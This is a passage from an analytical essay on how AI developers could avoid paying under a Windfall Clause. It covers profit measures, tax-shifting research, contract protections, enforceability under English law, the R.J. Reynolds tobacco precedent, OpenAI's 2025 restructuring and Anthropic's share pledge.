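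The parties would also have to decide whether early losses count. AI developers can lose billions of dollars a year before they make a profit, and including those years would reduce the average further. The American corporate alternative minimum tax uses averaging only to decide which companies it covers, generally those whose adjusted book profits average more than $1 billion over three years. A covered company then pays on each year's own profit. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the tax by falling below the threshold for a single year, and it doesn't reduce what a company above the threshold owes.

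### Revenue, payouts and market value

A clause based on revenue would make depreciation, provisions and share awards irrelevant. Spain's 2022 windfall levy on energy firms was charged on turnover and raised about €1.1 billion. However, two firms with the same revenue would owe the same amount even if one kept half of every dollar as profit and the other kept two cents. A supermarket chain could owe more than an AI developer with ten times its profit. Firms can also reduce the revenue they report by changing their role in a sale. When another merchant sells through Amazon's website, Amazon records its commission and fees rather than the full price. An AI developer that used its system to trade on financial markets might report large gains but very little revenue.

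Payouts to shareholders are harder to disguise, because cash has to leave the company. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a version that caps the dividends on each share and sends anything above the cap to the distributor. They compare it to OpenAI's capped-profit structure of 2019, which limited first-round investors' returns to a hundred times their investment. The clause would have to count share buybacks as well, since they also pay cash to shareholders. More seriously, a company need not pay anything out. Its share price would rise as it accumulated profits, and shareholders could sell some of their shares or borrow against them before the distributor received anything.

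Market value, the measure O'Keefe came to favour, would be the hardest of the three to push down, because moving profit from one year to another has little effect on the share price if investors understand what has happened. But a company could owe the charge in a year when it made no profit. Under a 1% charge, a company worth $5 trillion that earned nothing would owe $50 billion, and would have to borrow or issue shares to pay it. If the share price then collapsed, the company would have paid on a windfall it never received. If a company's shares do not trade, someone would have to estimate its market value.

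Profit remains the better main measure because a firm that has made a profit can usually pay, but market value might serve as a check. If a firm's market value rose tenfold while its counted profit stayed flat, the distributor would have a reason to look more closely.

### What multinational firms do about tax

Like a Windfall Clause, corporate tax is vulnerable because the amount due depends on figures the payer prepares. Governments have much more experience of this problem with corporate tax. They worry most about profit shifting, in which a corporate group records profit in a low-tax country instead of where it did the business that earned it.

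Corporate groups often shift profit through transfer pricing, which means setting the prices for sales between companies in the same group. If a British subsidiary pays a Bermudan one $10 billion to use a patent, the group's British profit falls by $10 billion and its Bermudan profit rises by the same amount. Tax rules require the "arm's length" price that unrelated companies would have agreed on, but unrelated companies may never have traded anything similar.

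*The Shell Files*, a report by the Dutch research and campaign group SOMO, shows how much room companies can have to choose where they report profit. It draws on confidential documents that emerged after a cyberattack on Shell in 2020. Shell's trading subsidiary in the Bahamas had 37 employees and made $6.2 billion between 2018 and 2023, when the country charged no corporate income tax. SOMO estimates that up to $5.6 billion of this could have been taxable elsewhere, assuming the office should have been about as profitable per employee as Shell's traders in Britain and the Netherlands. That assumption is open to argument, and Shell denies shifting profit. The documents also include a study that put the acceptable profit margin for one Dutch service company between 2.2% and 21.2%.

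### What happens to a windfall

Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2026), in *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls*, studied where mining and oil groups record sudden gains. Their study for the International Tax Observatory, a research group at the Paris School of Economics, covers 77 groups active in 206 countries between 2016 and 2023. It matches records of what each group extracted, and where, with the reports that large multinationals must give tax authorities on their profits, staff and taxes in each country. Many of these reports came from confidential French government files.

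They used changes in world commodity prices because they needed gains that firms had not produced by changing their business. They identified each group's main commodity from its revenues in 2010 to 2015, before the study period, so that a group could not affect the result by switching to a commodity whose price had risen. They then measured how profits in different countries responded when the price of the main commodity changed. One test compared a group's subsidiaries in tax havens with its other subsidiaries in countries where it extracted nothing.

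On average, the groups recorded about 12 cents of each dollar of profit in tax havens. Of each extra dollar of windfall profit, they recorded about 20 cents in havens and 80 cents in the countries where they extracted, with no measurable increase anywhere else. The groups differed widely, and the median group recorded only 5.7% of its profits in havens. When a group's profit rose by 10%, the havens' share rose by about one percentage point. The havens' share of losses did not rise similarly when prices fell.

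Standard economic models predict that when a jump in the oil price raises a group's profit, the havens' share will stay the same or shrink. In those models, a group disguises shifted profit among its genuine business dealings, so it can shift more only if it does more business, and a price jump adds none. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler allow for larger profits making shifting easier. In their version, the havens' share is proportional to π^(β − 1), where π is the group's profit and β measures how strongly profit eases shifting. The share grows with profit only if β is above 1, and their results imply that it is.

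The sample leaves out most Chinese groups and state-owned firms that produce mainly at home. Mining also differs from AI. For example, a company can transfer the rights to an AI model by contract but cannot move an oil field. An AI windfall could still resemble a price boom if a better model made profits grow much faster than staff or equipment. The finding gives some reason to expect that a signatory would try harder to avoid payment as its windfall grew.

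### Which tax tactics would still work

Shifting profit within a group would not lower a payment based on consolidated worldwide profit, because group accounts cancel payments between members. If a signatory's American parent pays its Irish subsidiary $200 billion to use a model, the parent's profit falls and the subsidiary's rises by the same amount, so the group's total does not change.

Chiocchetti, Moreau-Kastler and colleagues (2026), in *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens*, recommend basing windfall taxes on worldwide profit. France expected about €200 million from its 2022 windfall levy but collected €69 million. They link the shortfall to taxing only the profit that firms record locally, though it could have other causes. Governments that taxed worldwide profit would still have to agree on how to divide it among themselves, for example by sales or production. A Windfall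 Clause avoids this problem because it has a single payee.

The tactics that still work are those that change the group's total profit, and borrowing is probably the most important. Interest paid to an outside bank lowers that total, whereas interest paid by one subsidiary to another cancels out. Suppose a signatory in the 20% bracket borrows $1 trillion at 5% and gives the money to its shareholders. The interest reduces its profit by $50 billion a year and its payment under the clause by $10 billion a year. The shareholders have in effect received part of the future windfall early, without the distributor's share being deducted. Many countries limit the interest that companies can deduct from taxable profit, often to 30% of a measure of earnings. A clause could set a similar limit, or count profit before interest.

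Transfer pricing can still shrink the profit when the signatory deals with related companies outside its group. A founder who controls the signatory might own a separate company that charges it for patents or computing power. Those payments do not cancel out in the group's accounts, so the distributor would have to argue about the proper price, much as a tax authority does. Changing when profit is recorded works as well against a clause as against a tax, and spin-offs and unconsolidated ventures take profit out of the group altogether.

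### The global minimum tax as a model

The global minimum tax, which countries negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is the closest working model of a charge based on a corporate group's accounts. It is meant to ensure that large multinationals pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a group pays less, a government that has adopted the rules can collect the difference.

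The calculation starts with the profit or loss that each company in the group reports for the parent's consolidated accounts. The rules then add back income taxes, remove most dividends and gains on shareholdings of 10% or more, and disallow deductions for bribes and for fines of €50,000 or more. A group may replace the accounting cost of share awards with the amount it can deduct for tax. If it uses an accounting standard outside an approved list, it may also have to correct results that differ from international rules by more than €75 million in a year.

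Because the tax is calculated country by country, it still depends on arm's length prices between subsidiaries. A Windfall Clause could leave out the country-by-country calculation and use only the firm's total profit.

The tax generally covers groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years, so one low year does not exempt a group. When groups merge, the rules add together their revenues from before the merger. After a demerger, the threshold applies to each new group separately, so a group with revenue of €1 billion that split into two equal parts would fall outside the tax. A clause that copied these rules would work well for mergers, but firms could still reduce their payments through spin-offs.

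In January 2026, the countries participating in the global minimum tax agreed to exempt groups with American parents from its two cross-border charges, on the ground that the United States has its own minimum taxes. These groups must still pay the top-up taxes that individual countries levy on profits earned within their borders. The exemption covers most of the companies that might sign a Windfall Clause. It followed pressure from the American government, and a signatory with that much political support might also seek relief from its commitment under the Clause.

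A contract could copy most of the arithmetic in tax rules. It could start from audited group accounts, list the adjustments, fix the period over which equipment is written off, limit interest deductions and test thresholds over several years. But it could not give a distributor the power, which tax authorities often have, to demand records from people who never signed it, such as the signatory's banks, its suppliers or a founder's private company. Tax authorities also exchange the country-by-country reports that large groups must file. Most of those reports are confidential, so a distributor would see them only if the signatory had agreed to hand them over. A legislature can also change a tax when firms find a way around it, whereas a distributor would need the signatory's consent to change the contract.

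## Which contract terms could stop evasion, and could anyone enforce them?

A distributor's rights come mostly from the contract, so before the firm signs, the parties have to address foreseeable ways it could avoid payment. Banks face a similar problem, because a borrower could pay the loan out to shareholders or move its best assets elsewhere. Loan agreements therefore restrict what borrowers may do, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a Windfall Clause could use similar protections.

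| Way of avoiding payment | Term that addresses it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording profit in an affiliate | The parent signs and its affiliates guarantee the payment | A subsidiary's guarantee is harder to enforce |
| Paying shareholders first | No dividends or share buybacks until the firm has paid the distributor | The firm can pay shareholders in other ways |
| Selling or spinning off the AI | The new owner must sign the clause first | Staff can leave without any sale |
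| Selling the whole signatory | The buyer must sign the clause first | Investors can expect a lower price |
| Understating profit | Fixed accounting rules and an auditor chosen by the distributor | The rules go out of date |
| A method nobody foresaw | A ban on deals made mainly to avoid paying | Motive is hard to prove |

No term in a private contract can bind a government that takes the firm over.

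### Guarantees and buyers

A guarantee is a promise to pay another company's debt. It matters because a parent company may own little except shares in its subsidiaries. If the parent fails, the subsidiaries' own creditors have first claim on the subsidiaries' assets. With a guarantee from the subsidiary that holds the AI, the distributor could claim against that subsidiary directly, and the guarantee could continue after the parent sold the subsidiary or spun it off.

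Lenders find it easier to enforce a parent's guarantee of its subsidiary's debts than a subsidiary's guarantee of its parent's debts. O'Keefe and colleagues say this is because a subsidiary cannot stop its parent from running up debts. A subsidiary also tends to get little in return for its guarantee, so its other creditors may ask a court to cancel the guarantee.

To cover sales and spin-offs, the signatory could promise not to transfer a significant AI business unless the new owner first signs the same clause. If the signatory breaks this promise, the distributor can sue the signatory but usually has no claim against a buyer who didn't know about the promise. A registered security interest, which is a claim over property like a mortgage, would protect the distributor better because in American law it generally survives a sale that the holder did not approve. It could cover software and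 patents but not what engineers know. Banks would also be reluctant to lend to a firm whose main assets were already pledged.

A general ban on avoidance could follow the rule in many tax systems that disregards deals made mainly to avoid tax. The ban could require the signatory, which has the records, to prove that a deal had a genuine business purpose. But most spin-offs have one, so a rule based on size would probably work better. The distributor could be allowed to veto any deal that moved more than, say, 5% of the firm's AI revenue to a company not bound by the clause.

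### Protections that the law already supplies

O'Keefe and colleagues answer the worry about dividends by pointing out that a signatory would break the law if it paid shareholders money it owed the distributor. A Delaware company may generally pay dividends only from its surplus, which is its assets minus its debts and stated capital. A payment due under a binding clause counts as a debt. One exception lets a company without a surplus pay dividends from its profits for the current or previous year. Companies rarely use it, and the contract could require the signatory to pay the distributor first.

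Dividends do not reduce what a firm owes, because the clause counts profit before the firm pays them. The remaining risk is that a signatory pays out its profits during the year, before anyone has calculated what it owes. Quarterly payments to the distributor would reduce that risk.

A firm can also pay its shareholders without declaring a dividend. Will Greenman, in comments on an online series about the clause, asked what would happen if a signatory bought assets from its shareholders at inflated prices. If a signatory in the 20% bracket paid $100 billion for patents worth $10 billion and then wrote off the difference, its shareholders would gain $90 billion and it would owe $18 billion less. John Bridge, in *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, replied that shareholders were unlikely to own assets valuable enough to make such purchases look honest. An independent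 valuation of every large deal with a shareholder would be a more reliable safeguard than arguing later about whether the deal was honest.

Under American fraudulent conveyance law, a transfer to an affiliate may be a sign that the debtor meant to cheat its creditors. A creditor can also challenge a transfer if the debtor received too little in return and kept too little to pay its debts. A rich signatory that spun off its AI business early would probably have kept enough to pay them. These claims generally expire after four years, so a distributor might have no claim over a business spun off five years before the firm's windfall.

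The duty of good faith is weaker in England than in America, so *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends stating the contract's purpose at the beginning and adding specific prohibitions that do not depend on good faith. For example, the contract could require the developer to give a day's notice before transferring intellectual property in return for shares. The distributor could then ask a court to stop the transfer.

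### Would an English court make the firm pay?

Bridge, who also wrote *England & Wales & Windfalls*, concluded that English law would often leave the distributor without an adequate remedy. He was a law student at the time, recommended getting a barrister's opinion, and set the project aside in 2023. His argument is still the most detailed treatment of the problem.

When someone breaches a contract, courts usually award damages meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the loss depends on future events, a judge estimates the chance that they would have happened, but ignores a chance that is only "remote speculation". If a developer sold a promising AI system in breach of the clause, the distributor would have to persuade a judge that the system might soon earn more than 1% of world output. The developer would hold most of the evidence,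 and a sceptical judge might award almost nothing.

The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract promised. English judges generally refuse it where damages would be adequate, and they may think damages are adequate when the promise is to pay money. They also refuse it if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, although even a small payment would solve that problem. They will not order a developer to break a contract with an honest third party, so a buyer who acted in good faith would keep the AI. A shell company the developer set up to avoid the order would not have this protection.

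Bridge then compares the developer's cost of keeping its promise with its cost of breaking it. If it breaks the promise, it pays only if it loses in court, though it may then owe legal fees as well. Let P be the payment, L the extra legal cost of losing and x the chance of losing. Breaking the promise is cheaper on average whenever x(P + L) is less than P. With the $488 billion payment from the 2060 example and $1 billion in legal costs, a developer would save money on average by refusing to pay unless its chance of losing was above 99.8%.

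This leaves out public anger, political retaliation and the loss of staff, as Bridge acknowledges. Those costs would have to total about $97 billion to deter a developer with an 80% chance of losing. A tax authority can add a fine, but English courts strike down contractual penalties that are out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest.

The comparison applies better to early sales than to a refusal to pay a bill already due. Once the year has ended and an auditor has calculated the payment, the distributor can sue for a fixed debt and does not have to prove what a future windfall would have been worth. The firm's chance of losing could then be close to 100%, provided the courts still have power over it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that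 would help the signatory in court.

### Experts and agreed assumptions

Bridge proposes that a panel of experts, rather than a judge, should value the lost chance of a windfall. English courts rarely overturn such panels' decisions. But a developer would try to appoint people who doubted that AI would ever earn so much, and even fair-minded experts disagree widely. The developer would also know more about its own systems than the experts did, so it could break its promise when it thought the panel's estimate was too low.

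The contract could also record the parties' agreement that a windfall is a realistic possibility, so that the developer could not deny this in court. Bridge thinks a court would probably treat such a statement as a penalty, because it could lead to enormous damages for a loss that might never have occurred. He is not certain, because most penalty cases concern fixed sums and this statement would not set one.

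Neither proposal deals fully with a breach that happens before the windfall is visible. In Greenman's example, a shareholder privately believes that one of a developer's business units has a 30% chance of triggering the clause. The shareholder pushes the developer to sell the unit to a company that isn't bound by the clause, in exchange for shares that the developer passes on to its own shareholders. The shareholders therefore still own part of the AI, while the distributor has to prove what the unit was worth on the day of the sale.

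If success would mean a one-year profit of 3% of GWP, the distributor has lost a 30% chance of receiving 0.409% of GWP. In the $268 trillion economy, that chance is worth about $330 billion. Greenman suggests fixing the damages in advance, but thinks the distributor would still prefer specific performance.

An injunction before the sale would be better than either, because the distributor would need to show only that the contract prohibited the deal. Bridge objects that a developer could transfer intellectual property instantly and in secret. This is a serious problem with a private company, but a large listed company usually has to announce a major sale or spin-off and often needs months to complete it, which gives a distributor time to go to court.

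### The tobacco payments

American tobacco settlements have tested whether a long-term duty to pay survives a sale. In 1997 R.J. Reynolds and other cigarette makers settled Florida's claims over the cost of treating smokers by agreeing to pay the state every year forever. Each year's total depends partly on how many cigarettes the companies sell and on their profits, and they divide most of it by market share.

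Reynolds agreed in 2014 to sell the Winston, Salem, Kool and Maverick brands to ITG Brands, and completed the sale in June 2015. Legal Newsline's *R.J. Reynolds sold off cigarette brands but must still pay tobacco settlement* puts the price at $7 billion. ITG never joined Florida's tobacco settlement, and after the sale neither company paid the state for those brands. Reynolds argued that it should not have to pay for cigarettes it no longer sold, according to WUSF's *Florida Supreme Court Turns Down R.J. Reynolds Payment Fight* (2020).

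The Florida courts disagreed. A trial court ruled in 2018 that Reynolds must keep paying until ITG joined the settlement, and must calculate its share as if it still owned the brands. An appeal court upheld the ruling in July 2020 because "a contract is a contract". The judgment came to $92.6 million for Florida and $9.8 million for Philip Morris, another company in the settlement, according to Lexis Legal News (2020). Minnesota had already won a similar case over the same sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2019).

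Reynolds then recovered the money from ITG in Delaware. In the judgment that set the damages, *ITG Brands, LLC v. Reynolds American, Inc*, Will (2025) explains that ITG had agreed to take on liabilities arising from its use of the brands after the sale. Reynolds had paid Florida $251.5 million for the years 2015 to 2023, including $19.7 million of interest. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in December 2025. Reynolds's law firm, Jones Day (2025), put the amount at over $400 million through 2025. That figure probably includes interest on what ITG owed, because the yearly payments were only about $27 million.

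The case is encouraging for a distributor because selling the brands did not release Reynolds. It also suggests a useful term for a Windfall Clause, which would require a signatory that sells an AI business to keep counting that business's profits as its own until the buyer signs. Signatories would then have their own reason to insist that buyers sign.

But Florida had several advantages that a distributor would lack. It sued in its own courts. Cigarettes also keep their brand names after a sale, whereas a buyer can build an AI model into dozens of products. Philip Morris joined the case against Reynolds because it had to pay more when Reynolds counted fewer cigarettes. Under a Windfall Clause, one signatory's evasion would not increase what another owes, so competitors would have less reason to report it. Florida still waited until October 2020 for its first payment, more than five years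 after the sale.

### Payment in shares

A signatory could give the distributor non-voting shares instead of cash. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this mainly to help signatories raise money, since new investors could buy a class of shares with a stronger claim to the windfall than the distributor's.

Shares would also block several kinds of evasion. If the firm spun off its AI business, the distributor would receive shares in the new company along with the other shareholders. In a merger paid for in shares, it would receive shares in the buyer. If a government seized the firm and compensated its owners, the distributor would be compensated too. English courts are also more willing to order a company to hand over shares than to pay money, if the claimant could not buy equivalent shares elsewhere.

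The distributor gets these benefits only if it receives the shares early. If the firm only promises to issue shares once profits pass a threshold, the parties could still dispute how to measure profit. But early shares cost the firm far more at signing than a distant promise. A 5% stake in a $1 trillion company is worth $50 billion immediately, while O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the clause's cost at $649 million. Existing shareholders may also have to approve the new shares. In England, the default rules require a simple majority to issue them and 75% to waive existing shareholders' right to buy them first.

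If the firm later issues new shares, the distributor's percentage falls. This doesn't harm the distributor if investors pay a fair price, because the company gains as much as the new shares are worth, but the distributor loses if the firm sells shares to insiders for less than they are worth.

Exempting new shares from the clause to reassure investors would create a larger loophole. Suppose a firm has 80 shares when it signs and owes at most 50% of its profit. If it issues 10 exempt shares, the clause covers only 80 of the 90 shares, and the most it can owe falls to 50% × 80/90, or 44.4%. A start-up might raise money many times and pay its staff in shares until the original shares made up only 1% of the total. It would then owe at most 0.5% of its profit. It could also sell exempt shares and use the money to buy back the original ones.

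A safer version would give the distributor a special class of shares at signing. These would be held in trust and pay out only after the other shareholders had received a large fixed amount, so they would be worth little at first but a great deal after a windfall.

### OpenAI's profit caps

OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit structure similarly gave its non-profit a claim to everything above the caps on investors' returns. O'Keefe and colleagues describe several safeguards. The non-profit's board controlled the company, which had to put its mission before profit. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did could not vote when profit and the mission might conflict.

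Press reports in 2023 described a change that would let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double them in less than four years. In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the caps and became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the caps. It received about 26% of the shares, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

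The non-profit's board and Microsoft, the largest outside investor, agreed to the exchange. The public, which the non-profit exists to benefit, had no vote. After OpenAI accepted certain conditions, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, said they would not object. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide matters of safety and security, and a committee of the foundation can stop a model's release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

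Whether the public lost depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Let V be everything the company ever pays its owners, and C the total of the caps. Under the old structure, the non-profit would have received V − C, or nothing if V was below C. With 26% of the shares, it receives 0.26V, ignoring later share issues and its right to extra shares. The old structure would therefore have been better for the non-profit only if V is more than about 1.35 times C.

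If the caps added up to $1 trillion, for example, and OpenAI eventually paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the old structure and would receive $1.3 trillion under the new one. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing before and would now receive $260 billion.

Critics of the change can therefore point out that the non-profit gave up the most in the case the caps were meant for, an enormous windfall. Defenders can reply that the caps were so high that the non-profit might never have received anything, that investors might have refused to provide enough money under them, and that the foundation can start spending now. Its stake would also bring in more than the illustrative Windfall Function at any profit below about 13% of GWP, ignoring tax and dilution. Both arguments are reasonable, but the episode is a discouraging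 precedent for a Windfall Clause because OpenAI replaced its promise before any windfall arrived, and did so openly and with the regulators' acceptance.

### Anthropic's pledge, and who can release a firm

In October 2026 Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares. A holding of that size pays more than the Windfall Function at lower profits, but less at very high ones. If a company's profits were 1% of gross world product (GWP), 5% of them would be 0.05% of GWP, compared with 0.009% under the function. The two amounts are equal when profits are about 1.27% of GWP. At 10% of GWP, the function would require more than three times as much as the holding would pay.

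How firmly a pledge binds a company depends on whether anyone else can enforce it. A board can usually withdraw a general statement of intent, but it cannot take back shares it has already given to an independent charity. A promise to a named charity that has not yet received anything falls between those cases. O'Keefe and colleagues note that American courts have traditionally favoured enforcing such promises. California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, still requires the charity or someone else to have acted because of the promise, for example by setting up an organisation to spend the money.

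OpenAI cannot take back the foundation's shares either, but the foundation could sell them or agree to new terms. The attorneys general are the main outside check on the foundation's decisions. Usually only they can sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds, and O'Keefe and colleagues observe that attorneys general have little incentive to bring such suits.

The same weakness would affect a Windfall Clause, because the distributor could agree to release the signatory or accept a much smaller payment. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a proposal by the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne that a charity's founding documents give an outside organisation the right to monitor its managers and sue them if they neglect its purpose. If the distributor's documents included such a right, the outside organisation could challenge a low settlement in court. It would need its own funding, since neither the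 signatory nor the distributor would want to pay for the lawsuit.
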